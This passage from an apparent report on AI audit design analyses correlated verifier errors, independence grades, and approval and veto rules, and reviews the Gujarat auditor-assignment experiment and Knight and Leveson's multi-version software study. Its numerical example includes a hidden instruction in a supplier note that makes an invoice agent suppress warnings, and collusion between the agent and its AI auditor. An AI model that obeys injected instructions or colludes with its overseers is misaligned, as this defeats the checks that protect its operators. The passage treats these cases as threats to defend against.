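The same paper explains the correlation with a model that reliability engineers use for backup equipment. Each component that two reviewers share, such as an AI model or a set of tools, has some chance of making both miss a fault for the same reason. If one shared component does this for 3% of faults and another for 1%, and they act independently, at least one of them does so for 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4%, of faults. Call this combined chance *γ*. When no shared component is to blame, each reviewer still misses the fault with some probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* reviewers miss is then

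*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ᵏ.

As *k* grows, the term containing *q* shrinks towards zero but *γ* remains, so adding similar reviewers cannot push the chance of a miss below *γ*. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.4375, *γ* is about 4.6% and *q* about 5.6%. Two reviewers then miss 4.94% of faults, three miss 4.65%, and a hundred would miss 4.64%.

This is a strong argument for spending money on a different kind of verifier instead of another similar one. But Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that 4.6% is only the highest floor consistent with the miss rate and the correlation, so the actual floor could be lower.

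To see why, suppose each fault has a difficulty, defined as the share of similar verifiers that would miss it. The average difficulty is 10%, and the average of the difficulty squared, which is the chance that two verifiers both miss a fault, is 4.94%. Many patterns of difficulty fit those two averages. In the common-cause model, 4.64% of faults are missed by every similar verifier, and the rest are all fairly easy. In another pattern, some faults are very hard but none is impossible, so adding verifiers would keep reducing the share of faults that all of them miss, with no floor. For example, if 90% of verifiers miss a fault, two verifiers will both miss it 81% of the time, but twenty will all miss it only 12% of the time.

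| Number of similar verifiers | All miss, common-cause model | All miss, if faults vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |
| No limit | 4.64% | 0% |

The floor, meaning the share of faults that every verifier misses, cannot exceed 4.94%, because that is the share that two verifiers both miss. Two verifiers will both miss some faults by chance, and allowing for this lowers the maximum to 4.64%. The true floor could be anywhere from zero to 4.64%.

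*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which concerns software development by AI agents, uses another formula, *pᴷ* + *ρ*(*p* − *pᴷ*) for *K* verifiers. It gives the same 4.94% for two verifiers and levels off at about 4.4% as more are added. The paper's simulations match the formula closely, which confirms the algebra but can't show which pattern real auditors follow. To find that out, someone would have to give the same known faults to at least three real verifiers, since the patterns look identical with only two.

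Verifiers that share no components can still make correlated errors. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Auditors may do the same, so removing shared components may lower the correlation without bringing it to zero.

### Three grades of independence

A verifier can be independent in some respects but not others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the AI system it examines, and who could alter the evidence without anyone noticing.

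| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared technology | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The AI system, whose own account is the evidence |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator, who keeps the logs |
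| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Another vendor's model and tools, with at most a common cloud service | The provider, by inventing a record before signing it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor | No common AI model, and an independent source of data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

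Under the paper's scoring, an audit gets at most 1 for technology if a developer won't disclose which technology it uses, because there may be a connection that hasn't been disclosed. A human who repeats a check by hand can score 3, as can a simple program that anyone can rerun, because neither shares an AI model with the system.

The audit's overall grade is its lowest grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for control, but if it used the developer's AI model to read the system's own account of its behaviour, the audit would score 0 overall. The lowest grade decides because anyone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest point. A corrupt auditor can approve anything, an auditor with the developer's blind spots will miss what the developer missed, and an honest and skilful auditor will reach the wrong conclusion from false records. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent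 Economy* (Baxi, 2026) applies the same rule to test scores, so an AI agent cannot offset a bad result on one test with a good result on another.

The third column of grades shows a gap in the $85 million calculation. If Fenwick, the insurer and the institute all rely on logs that Larkspur keeps, Larkspur can deceive all three by altering the logs once, without bribing any of them. This would take an engineer an afternoon, though Larkspur would also risk being found out. Three approvals based on the same alterable records add almost no protection against a dishonest developer, however different the verifiers are.

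Genuine records can also mislead by being incomplete. One verification company found that 82 records in its archive might cover only part of the page they came from, mostly because its software had stopped reading at a size limit. Anyone could confirm that nobody had tampered with those records, but a reader might have assumed that each one covered the whole page. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would therefore state, beside the grades, what each record covers and what it leaves out.

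### What the numerical study found

The paper works through an example in which an AI agent reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and flags problems. It considers four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and collusion between the agent and the AI system that audits it. The chance that an audit reveals a fault is the chance that the auditor finds it multiplied by the chance that the auditor then reports it. If the evidence contains no trace of the fault, the chance of revealing it is zero.

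The authors assumed values for these quantities, without measuring any of them, and calculated what would follow. They assumed that an auditor misses 10% of faults. Of the faults it catches, an internal team reports 60%, an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party reports all of them. They also assumed that when an auditor uses the developer's own AI model, 90% of its misses have a common cause, falling to 46% with another vendor's model and 5% with the most independent technology. The 46% comes from the panel of AI judges, and the 5% from an engineering standard for electronic safety equipment.

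With these values, an internal team that uses the developer's AI model and ordinary logs finds and reports 5.9% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices that the agent missed. It finds no faults of the other two kinds, because ordinary logs are assumed to leave no trace of them. An outside firm with another vendor's model, fixed checks and secure records finds at least 77.3% of each kind of fault. If a regulator appoints the auditor and nothing else changes, that minimum rises to 85.9%.

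In the most surprising comparison, an outside firm that uses the developer's own AI model finds as few as 8.9% of some kinds of fault, while an internal team that uses different technology and secure records finds at least 51.6% of every kind. The paper concludes that, with these values, different technology is worth about six times as much as an outside auditor.

That conclusion doesn't apply to bribery. In the paper, the internal team reports 60% of what it finds however much money is at stake, and the paper assumes that nobody colludes in ways its grades do not capture. A team whose employer stands to gain $50 million from its silence might report much less. If it reported 10%, it would find and report only 8.6% of the hardest faults, slightly less than the outside firm. The study therefore supports using different technology to protect against honest error, but it offers little guidance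 on what to do when someone is paying the auditor to keep quiet.

The size of the other effects also depends on the declared values. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under the paper's other plausible assumptions. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if fixed checks do not improve detection of hidden instructions and secret arrangements. The calculations do support one qualitative point, that an unlimited number of auditors using the developer's own AI model could leave up to 9% of faults undetected, compared with 4.91% for the developer and one auditor using another vendor's model. A fully independent pair would miss 1%, but none of the paper's grades achieves that for faults that a fixed check cannot settle.

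The paper also tests the weakest-link rule on all 64 possible combinations of grades. Averaging the three grades overstated the protection in 92% of cases, while taking the lowest did so in 27%. Multiplying them did slightly better. But audits with the same overall grade could differ widely: those with an overall grade of 1 found between 0% and 51.6% of the hardest faults. Buyers and regulators therefore need to see all three grades, and the paper recommends that every report include them.

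### Checking the same thing or different things

The protection that agreement adds, if any, also depends on whether the verifiers examine the same question. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, in which each piece of evidence independently supports the same claim, from complementary arguments, in which each piece covers a different part of the claim. Tests and a mathematical proof that a program works are alternatives, so if one turns out to be worthless, the other still supports the claim.

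Now suppose Fenwick checks only the model's resistance to criminal requests, the insurer checks only Larkspur's financial controls, and the institute checks only whether thieves could steal the model. All three must approve, but only Fenwick would look for an attack split across several accounts, so Larkspur can hide a weakness to such attacks by paying Fenwick alone $5 million. The price of hiding a fault is the combined price of the verifiers who could find it, so including signers who couldn't find it overstates it.

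Dividing the work also adds uncertainty when the conclusion depends on every part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined an argument that required all seven of its independent claims to be true. With 95% confidence in each claim, confidence in the whole argument would be only about 70%. Reaching 95% overall would require 99.3% confidence in each. The paper suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

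Safety engineers have long argued for that kind of overlap. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood asked whether different arguments could make a claim about software more credible, in the way that different designs are used to make software more reliable. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* starts from the same comparison, that if a system with two different versions should fail less often than either version alone, a claim with two different supports should deserve more confidence. For AI audits, this favours having verifiers check for the same most dangerous faults by different means.

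*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups more than 20 ways of checking whether countries obey rules on large AI systems into six layers. Each layer contains one method for each part of the task, because a country can cheat if even one part is poorly checked. With several layers, each part has more than one check.

### Rules that count the kind of verifier

Several recent designs for supervising AI agents include these ideas in their approval rules. The designs cover decisions that software makes in seconds or minutes, such as whether to let an agent change a network, but the same reasoning applies to slower audits by people.

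A rule that only counts votes can lose the benefit of having different kinds of verifier. If four of five verifiers read the same policy documents and the fifth simulates what the system will do, a rule requiring four approvals can pass the system even though the fifth rejected it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) therefore proposes recording what kind of verifier cast each vote, and letting the rule require particular kinds or give some of them a veto. It suggests a mix of verifiers that check written policies, the current state of the equipment, the size and reversibility of possible damage, and simulated effects, with human supervision for exceptional cases.

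*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) also limits how similar the verifiers may be. A fixed procedure goes down a ranked list and adds a verifier only if its failures are not too closely correlated with those of any verifier already chosen. It stops once the group is large enough and includes every kind of verifier that holds a veto. More dangerous decisions require more agreement and less correlation. Anyone with the same list can rerun the selection, so a developer can't quietly assemble a friendly group. However, the procedure requires knowing the correlations in advance, and no one has measured them for AI auditors.

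*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) argues that an AI judge's opinion should be one signal among others, because AI judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or their own style. Its panel therefore combines AI judges with programs that check fixed conditions, programs that check receipts, and human arbiters.

### Wrongly failing sound systems

A rule that makes it harder for faulty systems to pass also makes it harder for sound ones. If each of three verifiers wrongly fails 5% of sound systems, and their errors are unrelated, requiring all three to approve would fail 14.3% of sound systems (1 − 0.95³). The table compares the rules, assuming that each verifier misses 10% of faulty systems and that corrupting a verifier costs the same whether the briber wants a pass or a fail.

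| Approvals needed | Price of an undeserved pass | False passes | False fails | Price of an undeserved fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | $5 million | 27.1% | 0.01% | $85 million |
| Two of three | $25 million | 2.8% | 0.7% | $25 million |
| All three | $85 million | 0.1% | 14.3% | $5 million |

Letting developers appeal would reduce false fails. Suppose a developer that fails one verifier can ask for a second check by another verifier of the same kind, whose errors are unrelated to the first's. Each kind would then wrongly fail only 0.25% of sound systems, and about 0.7% of sound systems would fail at least one of the three kinds. Faulty systems would also get a second chance, so each kind would pass 19% of them instead of 10%, and about 0.7% would pass all three. Compared with the two-of-three rule, this would wrongly fail about as many sound systems and pass a quarter as many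 faulty ones. But the developer must not choose the second verifier, and a verifier that uses the same methods as the first would repeat many of its errors.

An additional verifier can even make a pass less trustworthy. If 100 of 1,000 systems are faulty, one verifier with the usual error rates passes 10 faulty systems and 855 sound ones, so 1.16% of the systems that pass are faulty. If a second verifier misses the same 10 faults but wrongly fails 5% of the sound systems, the 10 faulty systems still pass but only about 812 sound ones do, and the faulty share rises to 1.22%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites an analysis by Toeda that reaches this result in general, and notes that its own model leaves out the cost of false findings and so always favours more auditing.

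### Verifiers with a veto

When every verifier must approve a system, any one of them can block it. A competitor could keep Larkspur's model off the market by corrupting only Fenwick, for $5 million. Fenwick could also demand money from Larkspur for its approval, the kind of extortion that Khalil and colleagues consider worse than bribery. A public institute might use its veto to settle a political quarrel.

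If a corrupt verifier fails an AI system, the developer will at least challenge the result, and regulators can help by requiring verifiers to give evidence for a veto. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a scheme for checking that a computer ran the AI model its operator claims it ran. In this scheme, one honest verifier can overrule a group of dishonest ones by submitting a mathematical proof of the error. A program checks the proof, so the verifier's reputation and the number of its opponents don't matter.

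AI audits can copy this only for faults that an auditor can demonstrate, such as a broken safeguard. If only those faults counted, a developer could pass by withholding what the auditor needs to demonstrate them.

A compromise is to treat a veto differently from a lack of approval. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a rule that allows a change to a wireless network only if every verifier that votes approves it. A single veto stops the change, and any other mixture of votes goes to a human. Each verifier has a narrow job. One, for example, vetoes changes that would leave some users with less than their guaranteed share of the network. The experiments used simulated votes, so they show how the rule behaves but not how often real verifiers would disagree. An AI audit could similarly let a verifier veto a system only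 for specified faults within its own field, and refer the verifier's other doubts to someone who can ask for more tests.

### Relying on the other verifiers' work

A verifier that expects others to find any fault has less reason to look carefully. Suppose 10% of models are faulty, a careful audit costs $500,000 and finds 90% of faults, and each verifier loses $100 million if a faulty model passes. A verifier working alone avoids an expected loss of $9 million by being careful. If one other verifier is already careful, a second careful audit helps only when the first misses the fault, so its expected value falls to $900,000. If two others are careful, a third careful audit is worth only $90,000, less than the $500,000 it costs. Two verifiers would therefore audit carefully and the third would sign without doing the work, so the public would see three approvals but have the protection of only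 two.

One remedy is to hold each verifier liable for its own verdict, even when another catches the fault. If a verifier had to pay $10 million for missing something that the others found, being careful would again be worth nearly $1 million to it. The verifiers would have to submit their verdicts before seeing each other's, so that a lazy one couldn't copy the answer. This would also discourage the cheap bribery Dal Bó described, because each verifier would risk a penalty for its own vote.

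*It Takes Two* (2024) proposes rewards instead of fines for people who check entries on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. The scheme pairs these verifiers at random and pays each according to how their report compares with their partner's. A verifier who approves everything without looking won't match a partner who found an error.

Both remedies work best when the verifiers look for the same errors in similar ways. Verifiers of different kinds should sometimes reach different findings, even when all are careful. The insurer might miss a fault that only a two-month attack could reveal, and a fine for missing it would push the insurer to copy the institute's methods. A regulator could avoid this by penalising each verifier only for missing faults that its own methods should have revealed. To find out which faults those are, the regulator could occasionally submit a system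 with a planted fault chosen to suit the verifier it wanted to test.

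## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the auditor

The economic models predict that auditors will report more honestly when the auditee cannot choose or pay them and when someone else repeats part of their work. Researchers can seldom test this on working auditors, because a regulator has to let them change the rules. In 2009 the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, agreed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results over the next two years. Smaller experiments with forensic psychologists and accountants test whether having a client biases an expert's judgement even when nobody offers a bribe.

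### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie is a nonprofit that funds evaluations of public programmes, including the audit scheme described here.) The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The firm measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, then sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

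To guard against conflicts of interest, the scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors for inaccurate reports and close plants that filed no audit.

Nobody involved thought the system worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the scheme because the regulator did nothing with the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School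 teaching case (2016), the court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to act on the audit findings.

### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues began with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose half of them for the new system. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. Of the 473 plants that remained, 233 were in the treatment group and 240 stayed under the old rules as a control group. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

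In the treatment group, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. The fee was high enough to cover a full set of measurements and leave a small profit. More auditors volunteered than the researchers needed.

Independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The colleges visited without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which readings the colleges would check. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for these clients.

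In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to their accuracy. For each pollutant *p*, they calculated

*Δ*ₚ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / *σ*ₚ,

where *σ*ₚ is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged these differences separately for water and air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks would score zero. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000.

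Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some control plants so that the researchers could compare auditors' accuracy under the two systems. The researchers did not give these results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### How often auditors reported false compliance

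In the control group, auditors' readings for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in chimney gases, clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% above it. The back-checks placed 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The back-checks did not show the cluster of readings below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have shown it if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. Plants also knew when their auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters or turned down their boilers for the day. That might explain some of the difference, but not why the back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors who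 had not measured anything found it cheaper to write down a number just inside the limit.

Across all pollutants in the control group, 44% of back-check readings exceeded the legal limit, while auditors reported violations in only about 16%. The table shows how much the new system reduced this gap. Its last two rows give, in percentage points, the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant minus the share that back-checks found compliant.

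| | All pollutants | Water | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Excess compliance reported by control auditors | 28.8 | 27.3 | 31.1 |
| Excess compliance reported by treatment auditors | 5.4 | 10.7 | −3.4 |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. They almost disappeared for air pollutants, where the estimated gap was slightly negative but within the margin of error, while more than a third of the gap remained for water pollutants. Auditors in the treatment group still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some were probably still understating pollution.

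The most informative comparison is between reports by the same firm under the two systems. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms had clients in both groups. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The same firms reported more violations when the plant could no longer choose and pay them and somebody might check their work, so the new system did not succeed simply by attracting more honest auditors.

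This comparison uses auditors' reports, so it could also reflect a difference in how much the plants polluted. A stricter version subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for the same plant and pollutant. Control auditors understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system reduced that by 0.21 standard deviations. Within the same firms, the estimated improvement was 0.15, but with so few matched readings it could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

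About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, which could distort the results if the missing plants differed between the groups. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to resemble the full sample, the estimated fall in false reports of compliance shrank from 23 percentage points to 19. The new system did not lead more plants to file, and especially dirty plants in the control group seem not to have filed. If audits are voluntary, an AI developer can likewise avoid a strict auditor by not being audited.

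### What the plants did about it

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, with readings in the final survey averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the control group's. Most of this came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30, while the fall of 0.05 for air could easily have been chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, gives a single figure, a 28% reduction in emissions of air and water pollutants, which obscures how little evidence there is that air pollution improved.

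Several control plants with very high readings account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11. They had reason to think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had a record of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which could cut their pollution substantially and still exceed the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It warned of closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. More accurate reports therefore exposed the worst polluters to a high risk of serious penalties,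 but gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to change.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 a plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though the cost figure includes only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. These benefits depended on a regulator that was able and willing to act. If nobody can delay a dangerous AI model or penalise its developer, a more accurate audit may inform the public without changing what the developer does.

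### What the experiment cannot separate

The treatment combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues say that their sample was too small to test the parts separately, and that some would probably do little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to invent readings if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring pollution.

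A higher fee alone would probably not have helped either. The new system raised an auditor's pay by an average of 21,000 rupees, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 in costs. An auditor that kept inventing readings could have kept the whole increase, unless it feared that a back-check would expose it. The results for audit firms that worked in both groups are also evidence against the idea that auditors became more honest because they were better off, since those firms could have drawn on the extra income for all their audits.

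The experiment also offers some separate evidence about paying auditors a bonus for accuracy. The pollution they reported for treatment plants fell during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, just as the bonus began. The control group showed no such jump. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year and that the bonus made them more accurate. But the researchers did not assign the bonus randomly, and other things changed at the same time, including the number of firms auditing treatment plants, which rose from 18 to 27. The estimate assumes that nothing else caused a sudden change in reporting.

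The evidence for back-checks alone is weaker. Auditors had no reason to expect back-checks at control plants until the surprise visits near the end of the study. Soon after a visit, they reported more accurately at control plants, but their reporting did not change at treatment plants, where they already expected checks. Duflo and colleagues regard this as tentative evidence that the risk of a back-check has an effect of its own. They have no such evidence for random assignment or central payment.

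A two-year experiment also cannot show what happens once everyone has learned the new rules. The researchers acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually begin to collude with auditors. Kofman and Lawarrée tried to solve this problem in theory by having two corruptible auditors check each other.

### Why an AI audit is harder to back-check

To back-check an auditor's pollution reading in Gujarat, a college could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the two numbers. Pollution varies from day to day, but over many readings an honest auditor's results should be close to the back-checks. An AI auditor may instead have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest auditors could disagree about that given the same evidence. Paying auditors for agreeing with a back-check might then encourage them to guess what the second auditor would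 conclude. A finding that a safeguard was broken is easier to recheck, but the developer would have to preserve the tested version of the model, its safeguards and its settings, and provide access to them.

Back-checks of this kind also don't catch errors caused by methods that the auditor and back-checker share. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, so if those procedures had missed a pollutant, both would have missed it.

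Random assignment is also easier with 34 audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar factories than with a handful of AI developers and a few organisations able to test their most advanced models. An auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing, assignments might need to last longer than a year. But longer assignments give the auditor and client more time to develop the kind of relationship the reform is meant to prevent.

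### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but the High Court had created the audit scheme and had to approve any changes, which took until 2015. The regulator then introduced random assignment and fixed fees through its software. J-PAL explains that this system gives neither auditors nor officials any choice over who audits a particular plant. Gujarat was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

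3ie said in its account of the reform that auditors' work would also be double-checked. But when 3ie followed up in 2019, the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials were reviewing the reports themselves. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie thinks a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay, though no official gave a reason.

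The experiment therefore does not estimate the effect of the system that Gujarat adopted. An auditor that the plant did not choose can still save money by inventing measurements if it knows that nobody will repeat them. The plant can also offer the auditor a bribe after the software has matched them. Random assignment should make both less attractive because the auditor can no longer hope that the plant will rehire it, but Duflo and colleagues' reasoning suggests that, without back-checks, a side payment could undermine a fixed fee.

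Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme, but in 2019 both still relied on plants to certify their own compliance. Neither had an existing system of outside auditors to reform, or a court order requiring one.

National rules came much later. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of registered auditors and leave their fees to later guidelines. They also bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project or auditing their own earlier work. But the rules list audits assigned by the project's owner among auditors' duties, so it is unclear how far random assignment will apply in practice.

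### Bias without a bribe

Commercial pressure can bias auditors who believe what they report, not just lead others to invent pollution readings. An experiment to test for this bias needs to give people the same evidence, assign them to different clients and compare their conclusions.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same four offenders from their case files. They led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. All the experts used two standard measures of risk, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defence.

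The gap was largest on a psychopathy checklist, which asks the assessor to judge traits such as a lack of remorse. It reached 0.85 standard deviations for one of the offenders. If scores follow a normal distribution, this means the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. The gap was smaller on the other measure, which mostly counts fixed facts such as the offender's age and past convictions, and so gave experts less room to favour their side.

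Murrie and his colleagues had already found differences in the same direction between opposing experts in real proceedings against sex offenders in Texas, but lawyers in those cases might have hired experts who already leaned their way. The experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so it showed that working for one side can itself produce a difference. It had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts, the defence's or both moved away from what they would otherwise have said. The size of the effect also may not carry over to auditing, because courts expect each side to hire its own expert, whereas an auditor is supposed to serve the public.

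Experiments on accounting come closer to the auditor's position. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman compared what people said publicly on behalf of an interested party with what they privately believed. The private judgements were biased too, even when participants had a clear incentive to be objective. Participants seem to have believed their biased assessments rather than knowingly lying for a client.

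Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described related results in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). In one experiment, students acted as auditors for either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. The sellers' auditors privately valued the company 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did, although both groups had the same information and could earn a reward for accuracy. In another experiment, 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm judged five ambiguous accounting cases. They were on average 30% more likely to accept a company's accounts when asked to imagine that the company had hired them than when asked to imagine working for a different firm that did business with it. The relationship was hypothetical, so no auditor stood to gain or lose a client.

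King's *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002) found that participants playing auditors came to trust managers too much, but that this bias disappeared when they belonged to groups that used social pressure to enforce their norms. A strong professional culture might therefore give auditors some protection. However, the experiment was a simplified game and did not show whether professional norms would survive years of dependence on a few large clients.

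The economic models in the earlier sections mostly treat a false report as a deliberate choice, so they don't account well for sincere bias. A larger penalty may not deter an auditor who thinks the report is true. The reward for accuracy in the laboratory did not remove the bias, whereas the bonus in Gujarat seems to have helped. One plausible reason is that an auditor in Gujarat could get the right answer by following a known procedure, while a person valuing a company had to judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Many conclusions in an AI audit depend more on this kind of judgment than on a known procedure.

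### Which influences the experiments support

The best-supported claim is that auditors report more truthfully when an outside body assigns and pays them and someone repeats part of their work. The evidence is a large randomised experiment with working auditors, but it covered only one industry and tested all the measures together. There is also randomised evidence that belonging to one side can bias an expert's judgement without a bribe. The accounting experiments support the same conclusion for auditors, but they used imagined clients and low stakes.

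These experiments did not separately estimate the effect of having an outsider appoint the auditor while the client still pays, or of having a central fund pay while the client still chooses. Anyone proposing to pool AI auditors' fees therefore cannot cite Gujarat's 80% reduction as the expected effect unless the proposal also includes random assignment and back-checks.

None of the studies tested other ways an auditee could influence an audit, such as narrowing the scope of the work, withholding evidence, editing the report or threatening to deny the auditor access to its next product. Gujarat's auditors needed access to a factory's chimney and drain, which the factory can't easily deny to an inspector with a legal right to enter. An AI auditor paid from a central fund could still depend on the developer for access to its model, records and staff.

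## Tests of whether additional verifiers add independent judgement

The earlier estimates of how often two verifiers miss the same fault rested largely on assumed values. Measuring this requires cases with known answers and several verifiers who examine them separately. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* acknowledges that nobody has done this for AI systems that audit other AI systems. The nearest evidence comes from programs that different people wrote to the same specification, AI models that judge text, and accounting firms that share an audit.

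### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some engineers tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and running all the versions side by side. Airbus used two programs to control parts of the A310's wings, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. This agreement rule fails when both programs make the same mistake. Estimates of how rarely that would happen assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

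In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that this screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million new inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

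Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In their published counts, an average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. Requiring the two to agree would therefore have caught roughly 98% of one program's failures. If failures had been independent, the two would have failed together on only about 0.4 inputs, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 30. An average correlation of only about 0.02 produced this gap. When individual failures are very rare, even a weak correlation can account for nearly all the joint ones,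 which matters for audits that look for rare but catastrophic faults.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these errors. They thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others, so that people working alone would make mistakes on the same parts.

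### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of the method, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a casual development process and too little testing. In UCLA's own study, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

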